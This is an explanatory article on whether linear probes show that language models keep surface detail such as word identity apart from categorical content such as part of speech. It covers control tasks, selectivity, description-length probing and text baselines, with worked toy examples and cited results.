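# Whether linear probes separate surface detail from categorical content in language model representations

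## What a linear probe measures and what "separate" can mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one, and transforms these vectors many times before making a prediction. Nobody designs the vectors by hand or labels their numbers, so researchers train small classifiers on them to find out what can be read from them. The simplest common kind is the linear probe, which can only weight the numbers and add them up.

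Probes and related linear methods have recovered many properties. Examples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) include the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Some properties are fine details of an input, such as which exact word it contains, while others concern the category of thing the input is about. The claim that a model keeps detail and category separate can mean at least four different things, and successful probes for both support only the weakest of them.

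### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. At one token position, following the update rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer 5 does this:

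vector after layer 5 = vector after layer 4 + attention output of layer 5 + feed-forward output of layer 5

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream is the running sum at a token position. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a researcher can choose from 320 hidden states for a ten-token sentence, not counting the embeddings.

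Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The embedding of the exact token is the first term in the sum, so traces of it may remain many layers up. They also noted that the stream has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole space and the model's matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It therefore makes more sense to ask which direction holds the category than which of the 4,096 coordinates does. A direction is any line through the space, and the inner product gives how far a hidden state lies along it.

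### The probe

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position, and attaches a label to each one, say the part of speech of the token. The probe then computes

scores = Wh + b

where W has one row of weights for each label and b has one number for each label. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the model frozen. For a numerical property, such as a latitude, one row is enough and the score itself is the prediction. The researcher then measures accuracy on inputs that played no part in the training. With 17 parts of speech and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, W already has 69,632 weights, which is plenty for fitting accidents of the training set.

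Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces classifiers of this sort to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. The word "probe" and the layer-by-layer use come from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, a probe on the raw pixels had an error rate of 99%. The rate was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost without interruption to 31% after the sixteenth and last block.

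A linear probe measures how far the network has put a property into a form that weighting and adding can extract. That form can improve from layer to layer, but the amount of information about the photograph cannot increase, because a later layer receives the image only through earlier ones. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a picture of a lion beside the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion at a glance.

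A linear probe can fail to find a property even when the model represents it. Lee and colleagues cite work finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, a shape that a single direction does not capture.

A probe can also succeed on a network that has not been trained. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from a large enough collection of random nonlinear features. In the paper's simulation, a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide, as well as it did from a trained one. The networks differed in how well the two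 variables predicted the features. At a width of 1,024 units, the variables accounted for 99% of the variation in the features of a network trained with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but only about 20% in the untrained network. These are simulations, and the paper's other experiments use vision models, but the mathematical argument does not depend on the kind of input. "Linearly decodable" should therefore mean that a probe beats a sensible baseline on inputs it was not trained on. The baseline might be the most frequent label, a simpler word vector or a randomised copy of the model.

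### Surface detail and categorical content

Here, surface detail means the properties that distinguish inputs within a category, such as the exact token, the wording, the number of characters or the proportions of a blend. Categorical content means the properties that many different inputs share, such as part of speech, semantic class, role in an event or sentence meaning. For example, "robin" and "trout" are different tokens that both name animals. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat fled from the dog that chased it" differ in wording and length but agree on who did the chasing. "Walked" and "sang" share only one letter, but both are in the past tense.

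Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) drew a similar line in an early benchmark, *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They set up ten probing tasks for sentence vectors and classed two as surface tasks, which can be solved just by looking at the tokens. One was to predict the sentence's length, in six bins, and the other was to identify which of 1,000 listed words the sentence contained. For tasks such as predicting the tense of the main verb, they made sure that no tested verb form had been a target in training, so that a classifier could not succeed by remembering individual verbs.

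The line between detail and category depends on what is being distinguished. "Bird" is a category for robins and sparrows, but a detail for someone who wants to tell animals from tools. The detail also usually determines the category, which causes trouble in nearly every experiment on the subject. Someone who knows that the word is "robin" knows that it names an animal, but someone who knows only that a word names an animal can't tell which word it is.

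### Four claims

Someone who says that a model separates surface detail from categorical content may be claiming any of the following.

1. Both are linearly decodable from the model's hidden states.
2. They are most decodable at different layers.
3. They lie along different directions in the hidden state.
4. One can be changed without disturbing the other, or the behaviour that depends on it.

Probe accuracy directly supports only Claim 1, which is modest. Residual streams seem to retain almost everything. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that take both pictures and text, and asked whether a certain object was present in each image. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered that object's colour and material, the attributes of objects the question never mentioned, and the amount of noise added to the image, nearly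 all of it close to perfectly. If so much can be recovered from a hidden state, finding two particular properties in it is little evidence of how the model arranges them.

### Four words in two models

A toy example shows the difference between claims 1 and 3. It uses four words, two for animals and two for tools, and two imaginary models. Model A's hidden states have three coordinates, while Model B's have only one, so its four words lie on a line. For simplicity, every occurrence of a word gives the same hidden state, so testing on new occurrences changes nothing.

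| Word | Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | animal | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| trout | animal | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| hammer | tool | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| saw | tool | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 |

In model A, the first coordinate gives the category. The other two identify the item within its category, with (1, 0) for the first animal or tool and (0, 1) for the second.

A category probe can classify every input correctly in both models. Its score is the first coordinate in A and the only coordinate in B, and it predicts "animal" if the score is positive.

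The item probe has to name the word, so it needs four rows. In model A, let each row of W be the vector of the word itself and set b to zero. Every word then scores 2 on its own row and at most 1 on any other, so the probe is always right. In model B it may look as if one line has no room for a four-way linear classifier, but it has. Use these scores:

- robin: 2h − 2
- trout: h − 0.5
- hammer: −h − 0.5
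- saw: −2h − 2

At h = 2 the scores are 2, 1.5, −2.5 and −6, and robin scores highest. At h = 1 they are 0, 0.5, −1.5 and −4, and trout scores highest. The tools mirror this pattern at negative values of h. The probe thus divides the line at 1.5, 0 and −1.5 into four intervals, one for each word.

Both probes reach 100% accuracy in both models, so claim 1 holds in both. Claim 3 holds only in A, where the category and the item vary along perpendicular directions. B has only one direction, and the category is the coarse position along it while the item is the fine position. A researcher could not tell the two models apart from the probes' accuracy alone.

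One could tell the two models apart by removing a direction. Setting the first coordinate of model A to zero removes the category, but the last two coordinates still distinguish the first item of each pair from the second. Removing the category direction from model B leaves nothing.

A transfer test can also tell A and B apart if it checks whether the distinction between items carries over to another category. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish robin from trout and then tries it on hammer and saw. In A, the probe compares the second coordinate with the third and sorts the tools correctly. In B, it cuts at 1.5, so both tools fall on the trout side. Testing whether the category distinction transfers does not help, because a probe trained on robin against hammer sorts trout and saw correctly in both models. That result would be good evidence that the category probe is more than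 a list of memorised words, but it does not show that category and item have different directions.

A linear probe's success also depends on the choice of label. Model B's probe fails if it has to predict whether an item is first or second within the category instead of the name, because the first items are at 2 and −1, the second items are at 1 and −2, and no single cut separates the two groups. This also happens outside toy cases. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at predicting whether a disc was black or white, but 99% accurate at predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, even though both labels described the same board. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that any statement about linear decodability should name the model, layer, property and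 dataset.

### Evidence for the stronger claims

Claim 2 calls for probes at every layer. Part-of-speech scores can be compared between layers 5 and 20, but comparing them with word-identity scores can mislead. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a speech model from which probes recovered the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They argue that these scores don't establish which of the two contributes more to the representation, because the scores have no common scale.

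One property can also stay decodable in the later layers where another peaks. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a guessing game with four nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq". Each word had a correct response, left or right. All the correct responses occasionally reversed without notice, so a good player had to infer which of two hidden contexts applied. The word's identity was decodable with about 99% accuracy on average and was already well established in the lower layers. In sessions where a model generalised the reversal to words it had not yet met in the new context, the hidden context became more decodable with depth, reaching 92% accuracy in the higher layers. This supports a one-sided form of claim 2, in which the abstract property peaks late but the word's identity stays decodable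 throughout.

The same experiment shows that, in real models, a probe can decode a feature accurately even when the feature's direction varies. Zeng and Wang also measured whether the direction from one context to the other was the same for different words, on a scale where 1 means perfectly parallel. The score for context was 0.50 in the successful sessions, even though decoding accuracy in those sessions averaged 86%. The score for word identity, measured across the two contexts, was 0.97.

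Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, explain why such a score is worth having. Their setting has the same layout as the four words: two shapes in two colours. They take the vector from circle to square among the red items, the same vector among the blue items, and the cosine α of the angle between the two. If a shape probe trained on red items is moved to blue ones and re-centred there, its error rate is approximately

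Φ(−α × D / 2σ)

where D is the distance between the blue square and the blue circle, σ is the spread of the blue items along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If D is four times σ, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5, and 50%, pure guessing, at α = 0.

Parallel directions are not enough to establish claim 3. In model B, the steps from trout to robin and from saw to hammer are both +1, so α is 1, as in model A. The score measures only whether one property keeps its direction as the other changes, so it does not show whether the two properties have different directions from each other.

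Settling that requires saying which of two directions belongs to a property. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the representation vector, which the hidden state gains when the property is present, from the probe vector, which reads the property off. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1). These vectors are only 45 degrees apart, but the probe vector (1, −1) responds to cat and gives zero for happy, and (0, 1) does the reverse. To read each property without interference from the other, each probe vector must be at right angles to the other property's representation vector, but the two representation vectors can overlap heavily. The angle between two trained probes is therefore weak evidence for or against claim 3. The trained direction is also not unique. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear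 Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, two differently constructed sets of vectors pointed in different directions but sorted the errors into three types about equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with about 35% for random vectors.

The same distinction matters when someone edits a hidden state, which is the subject of claim 4. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the usual rule that if two feature directions are not at right angles, moving along one also changes the other. In the cat example, this depends on which vector one adds. Adding (1, 1), the representation vector of happy, leaves the cat reading unchanged. Adding (0, 1), the vector that the happy probe uses, lowers the cat reading by one, so a direction that reads a property cleanly can be a poor choice for editing it.

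Even a clean edit of this kind only shows that one readout changed and another did not. Claim 4 also concerns behaviour, and a property can be decodable without the model using it. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built around entities such as cities and their attributes, therefore judges edits by the model's answers. In a typical example from *SAEBench* (2025), which adopts the test, the model should place Paris in Japan after the edit but still give French as the language spoken there. One score measures how often the intended attribute changes, another measures how well the other attributes are preserved, and the final score is their average. The second score penalises indiscriminate edits, such as replacing the whole hidden state for Paris with the one for Tokyo, which would change the country and everything else with it. In *MIB* (2025), another benchmark that uses these cities, whole-vector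 replacement fails completely, while more selective methods can generally change country, continent or language on its own.

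## Part-of-speech probes and random labels: did the probe learn the task itself?

Even claim 1, that a property is linearly decodable, can mean less than it seems to, because a probe learns from labelled examples. A probe that picks out the nouns in a text may have found something that the model's representations of nouns have in common. But it may instead have memorised a list of nouns, such as "river" and "table", which requires only that the representations identify each word. In that case, the probe's success is evidence about surface detail and provides little evidence about categorical content.

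Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how good a list a probe could learn.

### Part of speech and random tags

Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. ELMo gives each word a vector of 1,024 numbers at each of three layers. The bottom layer ignores context, and the two layers above it use the rest of the sentence. The real task was to label each word in a collection of annotated English text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or adjective. The training data had 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 words.

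The control task keeps the sentences, the vectors and the 45 tags, but changes which words get which tags:

1. Draw a tag at random for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Common tags come up more often, as they do in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.

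If "river" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every training and test sentence. The features that nouns share no longer help the probe, so it has to learn each word's tag separately. It can only guess the tags of words that were missing from its training data.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

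Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass the vector through one or more layers of nonlinear units before the final weighting. These are their results, in percent, for the first of ELMo's two context-sensitive layers:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
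| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP score about the same on part-of-speech tagging. The task is easy enough that both come close to the maximum score, so extra capacity makes almost no difference. The large MLP can use its extra capacity when the tags are random. It has about 1.07 million weights, compared with the linear probe's 46,000 or so, which is enough to learn an arbitrary tag for most of the words it is given.

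The linear probe would score about 71% if it learned the real tags no better than random ones, so the other 26 points of its accuracy depend on some regularity in the vectors. For the large MLP, that margin is only 4.5 points. The MLP could therefore have done nearly as well by memorizing a tag for each word, though this doesn't prove that it did.

Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random units during training, did not help the MLP, whose selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the probe increased selectivity. The rank-10 probe, which reduces each vector to ten numbers before choosing among the 45 tags, lost only 0.2 points of part-of-speech accuracy but more than 7 points on the random tags.

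### How much a linear probe can memorise

Linear probes can memorise too, and a short argument shows how much. Take n points in d dimensions, with n no larger than d + 1, and give each point i any target value y. A linear probe fits them all if it can find weights w and a constant b such that

w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i

These are n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations are independent and have an exact solution for any targets. Setting y to 1 for one label and −1 for the other separates any two groups. With more labels, solving the equations once per label gives each label its own row of weights.

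In a plane, d is 2, so a straight line can separate the black corners of a triangle from the white ones, whichever corners are black. The four corners of a square can be coloured black or white in 16 ways, and a line can separate the colours in 14 of them. It fails in the two cases where one diagonally opposite pair is black and the other is white.

If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a researcher could label 4,097 examples by tossing a coin and still find a linear probe with 100% training accuracy.

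Testing on new examples reveals that a probe has memorized random labels if each example got its own label, but not if each word type did, because the same words reappear in the test set. When the vectors for a word's occurrences lie close together, a probe that has fitted one label per word will usually label new occurrences correctly. ELMo's vectors have enough dimensions for a linear probe to fit arbitrary labels to at least 1,025 words, and the thousand most common words make up most of any English text. This is probably part of why a linear probe reached 71.2% on random tags.

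In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on 215 prompts from 16 task categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, with about 13 prompts per category. Two of the four models, Mistral-7B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. That is far more than the number of prompts, so a probe on either model could fit any assignment of the 16 labels to the prompts.

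With so few prompts, the result depends heavily on how a researcher chooses the test set. Holding out a fifth leaves 43 test prompts, fewer than three per category, and each one counts for 2.3 points of accuracy. If several navigation prompts follow one template, a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, and the probe may only need to recognise the template. Holding out whole templates prevents this.

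Bouwens reasonably reports only whether a category becomes decodable in early, middle or late layers, because the finer ordering depended heavily on how the hidden states were preprocessed. Its rank correlation with the default ordering fell to 0.287 when Bouwens used raw hidden states, and to 0.101 when each state was rescaled to the same length. With 16 categories to rank, the study also had at least an 80% chance of detecting agreement between models only if the correlation was about 0.65 or higher.

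*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how many training examples a probe needs. By this formula, a two-class linear probe on 4,096 numbers needs about 40,000 examples before its accuracy is almost certain to be within 5 points of the best that such a probe could achieve. But the formula counts the possible probes as 2³² times 4,097, whereas 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each allow 2³² to the power of 4,097. With that count, the requirement rises to about 73 million examples, so 40,000 examples don't guarantee that accuracy. The formula may still be a useful rule of thumb, because in the paper's experiments, datasets of the recommended sizes had more than 80% power to detect a difference between two probes.

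### Recognising the word is half of the control task

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. That is true of the random tags, which the model has never encountered. But to look up a word's tag, the probe must identify the word, and it can do that only from the vector. High control accuracy may therefore mean that the probe is powerful, that the word is easy to read from the vector, or both.

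In Hewitt and Liang's results, a linear probe's accuracy on random tags varied with the vectors it was trained on. It was 75.7% for an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, 71.2% for ELMo's first layer and 65.2% for its second. The kind of probe was the same each time, so the vectors must account for the differences. Hewitt and Liang questioned the common finding that ELMo's first layer represents part of speech better than its second, because the second layer has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0) despite slightly lower accuracy on real tags (96.6% against 97.2%). They suggested that probes on the first layer may get more help from word identity.

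Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used this point to object to control tasks. They measured control accuracy on GPT-2, a small transformer, and on a copy with randomized weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both models. Instead, it was lower on the randomized copy, falling from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP.

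Their own method uses no separate probe. They train a short series of input vectors, place it before the sentence and have the model predict the tag. On the random copy of the model, this scored 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that the added vectors learn little by themselves. By that standard, it was the method least able to learn the task on its own. But the check with random tags gave the opposite ranking. On the trained model, the method scored 74.5% on random tags and had the lowest selectivity of the three.

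This objection matters more here than in most uses of probing, because word identity is the surface detail in question. Selectivity is the probe's score on the category minus its score on random labels, and the second score partly measures how easily the probe can read word identity. A model that keeps both the category and word identity easy to read therefore gets low selectivity.

The four-word example shows how misleading that can be. Category probes were perfect both in model A, which has separate directions for category and item, and in model B, which puts everything on one line. A control task assigns each of the four words one of two labels at random, so there are 16 possible labelings.

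- In model A the words lie at the corners of a rectangle. A linear probe can reproduce 14 of the 16 labellings and gets three words right in the other two. Its average control accuracy is 96.9%, so selectivity is 3.1 points.
- In model B a single cut can reproduce only 8 of the 16 labellings, and the probe gets three words right in the rest. Its average control accuracy is 87.5%, so selectivity is 12.5 points.

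Model B is four times as selective as model A, although only model A separates category from item. Selectivity is therefore not evidence for claim 3, and comparing it between models or layers can lead to the wrong conclusion.

Selectivity can even be negative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two small Pythia transformers at 19 stages of training. One task was to predict each word's distance from the word it grammatically depends on, and another was to predict its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control probes beat the real ones on both tasks at every stage. Wang and colleagues explain that these properties depend more on context than on the word, while the word itself is easy to read from the residual stream. The real probes still improved steadily, so a negative score doesn't mean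 that the model had learned nothing about grammar.

### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard a task is to learn from the hidden states, as well as how well the trained probe performs. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 2 bits when p is 1/4, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and almost none when p is close to 1.

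Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated one would be expensive to send. The online code avoids sending it. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their hidden states), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

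where K is the number of possible labels, the S blocks end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Take 16 words, four possible tags and blocks that end at words 4, 8 and 16. Suppose that the real tags follow a pattern the probe picks up quickly, and that the random ones do not:

| Block | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–4, no probe | 4 × 2 = 8 bits | 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
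| Words 5–8 | p = 1/2: 4 × 1 = 4 bits | p = 1/4: 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| Words 9–16 | p = 0.9: 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 bits | p = 1/2: 8 × 1 = 8 bits |
| Total | 13.2 bits | 24 bits |

Without a probe, encoding all 16 tags would take 32 bits. After training on all 16 words, the two probes might reach the same accuracy, but the total number of bits would still be higher for the random tags because they took longer to learn.

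Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's data, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the unselective probes. Their first block was 0.1% of the data. Costs are in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Cost, real tags | Cost, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom, no context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
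| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the bottom layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on context. Vectors at this layer ignore context, so the vector for "saw" is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb. Yet encoding the random tags takes 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones, because the probe has to learn the random tags separately for each word.

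Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, replacing the weights above ELMo's bottom layer with random ones lowered the accuracy of a first-layer probe only slightly, from 97.8% to 95.7%, but raised its description length from 192 to 294 kilobits. Changing the random seed was also enough to reverse the accuracy ranking of the first and second layers, while their description lengths stayed well apart.

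The control task still depends on word identity when it is measured by description length, but a researcher can look at the two quantities separately. With the same kind of probe, the description length of the random tags rises from 302 to 515 to 717 kilobits going up the layers, so word identity becomes harder to read. The real tags have the shortest description length at the first layer. Selectivity was higher at the second layer, apparently because that layer is slightly worse for part of speech and much worse for word identity, and subtracting one score from the other makes this look like an improvement. For the question of detail and category, the two separate lengths are more useful than their difference. They still depend on the probe and dataset, however, and 96 kilobits means little except in comparison with other description lengths from the same data.

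### Linear or nonlinear probes

The main argument for nonlinear probes is that linear ones can miss a property the model represents, as with the circle of weekdays. Hewitt and Liang found some sign of this when they trained probes to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. An MLP with two hidden layers was 93.9% accurate, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the MLP was also more accurate on the control task, at 92.0% compared with 82.4%, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from ELMo.

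The counterargument is that a nonlinear probe can work out a property that the model itself has not. If a hidden state holds as much information as the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang may have seen a small case of this. Their MLP often tagged the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suspected that the MLP had detected "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them into a category of its own.

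Comparisons between linear and MLP probes often differ in more than the type of probe. In Li and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, the MLP scored 94.0% on part of speech and the linear probe scored 89.6%. But the MLP used a trained mixture of all the layers and the linear probe used only the last, so the gap can't be attributed to nonlinearity.

In recent work, the choice between a linear probe and an MLP often makes little difference. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) tests probes for misconceptions using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. A two-layer MLP scored lower than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons and was never ahead by more than 0.012. One exception is *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how far a model's written reasoning determines its answer, where an MLP gained about 7 percentage points on a three-way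 classification. The study kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split, so repeated questions do not explain the gain.

A linear probe is the better default for claims about directions, because its weights at least define a direction. When an MLP probe is much more accurate, either the model stores the property nonlinearly or the probe has computed it from other features, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

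### Control tasks in 2026

Researchers still regularly use selectivity. Li and Subramani (2025) report it for 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) maps psycholinguistic features across layers twice, once by selectivity and once by the raw score. But researchers now use "control task" for several different designs, and the same selectivity score means different things in each.

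A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the method as assigning random labels to inputs and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This description omits the rule that a word gets the same label each time it appears. Without that rule, nothing the probe learns from the random labels applies to the test set, so control accuracy stays near chance and selectivity is roughly the probe's accuracy on the real task minus chance.

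*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control of this kind for small networks trained on formal tasks such as parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even). The control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. Average control accuracy on parity stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This gap is good evidence against overfitting, but the control doesn't test how easily a probe can recognise individual inputs.

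In Wang and colleagues' study, the training and test sets for part of speech share word types, so a control probe can succeed by memorising words. For tasks such as predicting how common a word is, they put different word types in the two sets. The control probe then did worse than a constant guess and got a negative score, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score, so selectivities from the two groups of tasks are not comparable.

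Splitting by word type can also replace the control task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, with no word appearing in both training and test data. They argue that memorising words then can't help the probe on the test data, so a control task would add nothing. This holds for exact words but is less certain for related ones, since "apple" and "apples" are different types with the same number of p's.

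When words have to recur, a researcher can directly measure how well they predict the real labels. Wang and colleagues did this for a probe that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. They chose sentences with at least one misleading noun between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, and a rule that used only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached about 93%. That single word could therefore account for most of the probe's advantage over guessing, but not for the last 8 points or so.

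## Category probes that may be reading the wording

Keeping training words out of the test set stops a probe from succeeding by memorising words. But many categories apply to whole sentences, such as whether a statement is true or what a question asks for. Sentences in the same category often share some wording, so a probe can use that wording to classify new sentences correctly. Control tasks do not reveal this, because their random labels are unrelated to the shared wording as well as to the category.

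### A probe that follows a cue word

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell questions that ask for a design from questions that ask for a fact. The word "design" appears in 90% of the design questions. It also appears in 10% of the fact questions, such as "Who won the design competition for the Sydney Opera House?" Each hidden state has two coordinates:

- The cue coordinate is 1 if the question contains "design" and −1 if it doesn't.
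- The category coordinate is 1 for design questions and −1 for fact questions, except that it has the wrong sign in a random 20% of cases.

If both categories are equally common, logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, arrives at

score = 2.2 × cue + 1.4 × category

The weights are the natural logarithms of 90/10 and 80/20. The cue has the larger weight, so it decides every case in which the two coordinates disagree. The probe is right 90% of the time, exactly as often as a program that searches for the word "design". On new questions, its accuracy depends entirely on how often the cue fits the category:

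| Questions where the cue fits | Trained probe | Category coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

In the second row, the probe does no better than guessing, although the hidden states still contain a coordinate that is right 80% of the time.

### Six levels of exam question

Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy to sort questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require, from Remember to Create. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) tested whether language models represent these levels. They took 188 questions per level, 1,128 in all, from a collection of students' queries in computer science courses and a collection of multiple-choice questions. They ran the questions through four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained a linear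 probe at every layer on the hidden state of the last token.

The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. But the levels have typical verbs, such as "define" and "list" for Remember, "justify" for Evaluate and "design" for Create. Raimondi and Gabbrielli therefore also trained classifiers on the text alone. One used TF-IDF, which represents a text by the words it contains, ignoring their order and giving rare words more weight. It reached 73% accuracy. Another used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarises sentences, and reached 62%.

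Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against such a baseline, which he calls the floor:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. If the ceiling is 100%, the Bloom probes' improvement over word counts is (90 − 73) / (100 − 73), or 63%, of the largest possible improvement.

Some of the probes' 17-point lead over the TF-IDF classifier may come from a better reading of the same verbs rather than from representing abstract categories. A TF-IDF classifier trained on "list" but not "enumerate" can't link the two, while a language model gives these near-synonyms similar vectors. The model's hidden states also reflect which verb governs the question. The probes' mistakes are consistent with both explanations. Most were between neighbouring levels, as one would expect if the models represented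 the order of the levels. But the probes also confused Apply with Create, which are not neighbours, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because questions at both levels are often phrased as commands.

A text baseline that matches a probe's accuracy is also inconclusive. Garg re-examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden states with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier using only n-grams (short runs of consecutive words or characters) from the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them.

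How well words alone predict a category varies widely. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) measures this by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A classifier using TF-IDF, a weighted word count, reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic messages and jailbreak attempts, but 0.83 on sentiment, where negative words can appear in praise, as in "not bad".

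A probe on the input embeddings is a somewhat stricter baseline. Similar words have similar embeddings, so this probe can generalise from "list" to "enumerate". *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) includes both baselines in a test with ten emotions. TF-IDF scored 54.6%, the embedding probe 54.5% and a probe at layer 11 63.6%. The nine-point gain at layer 11 probably comes from the way the layers combine words. They could be representing an abstract emotion or a set of phrases such as "let me down".

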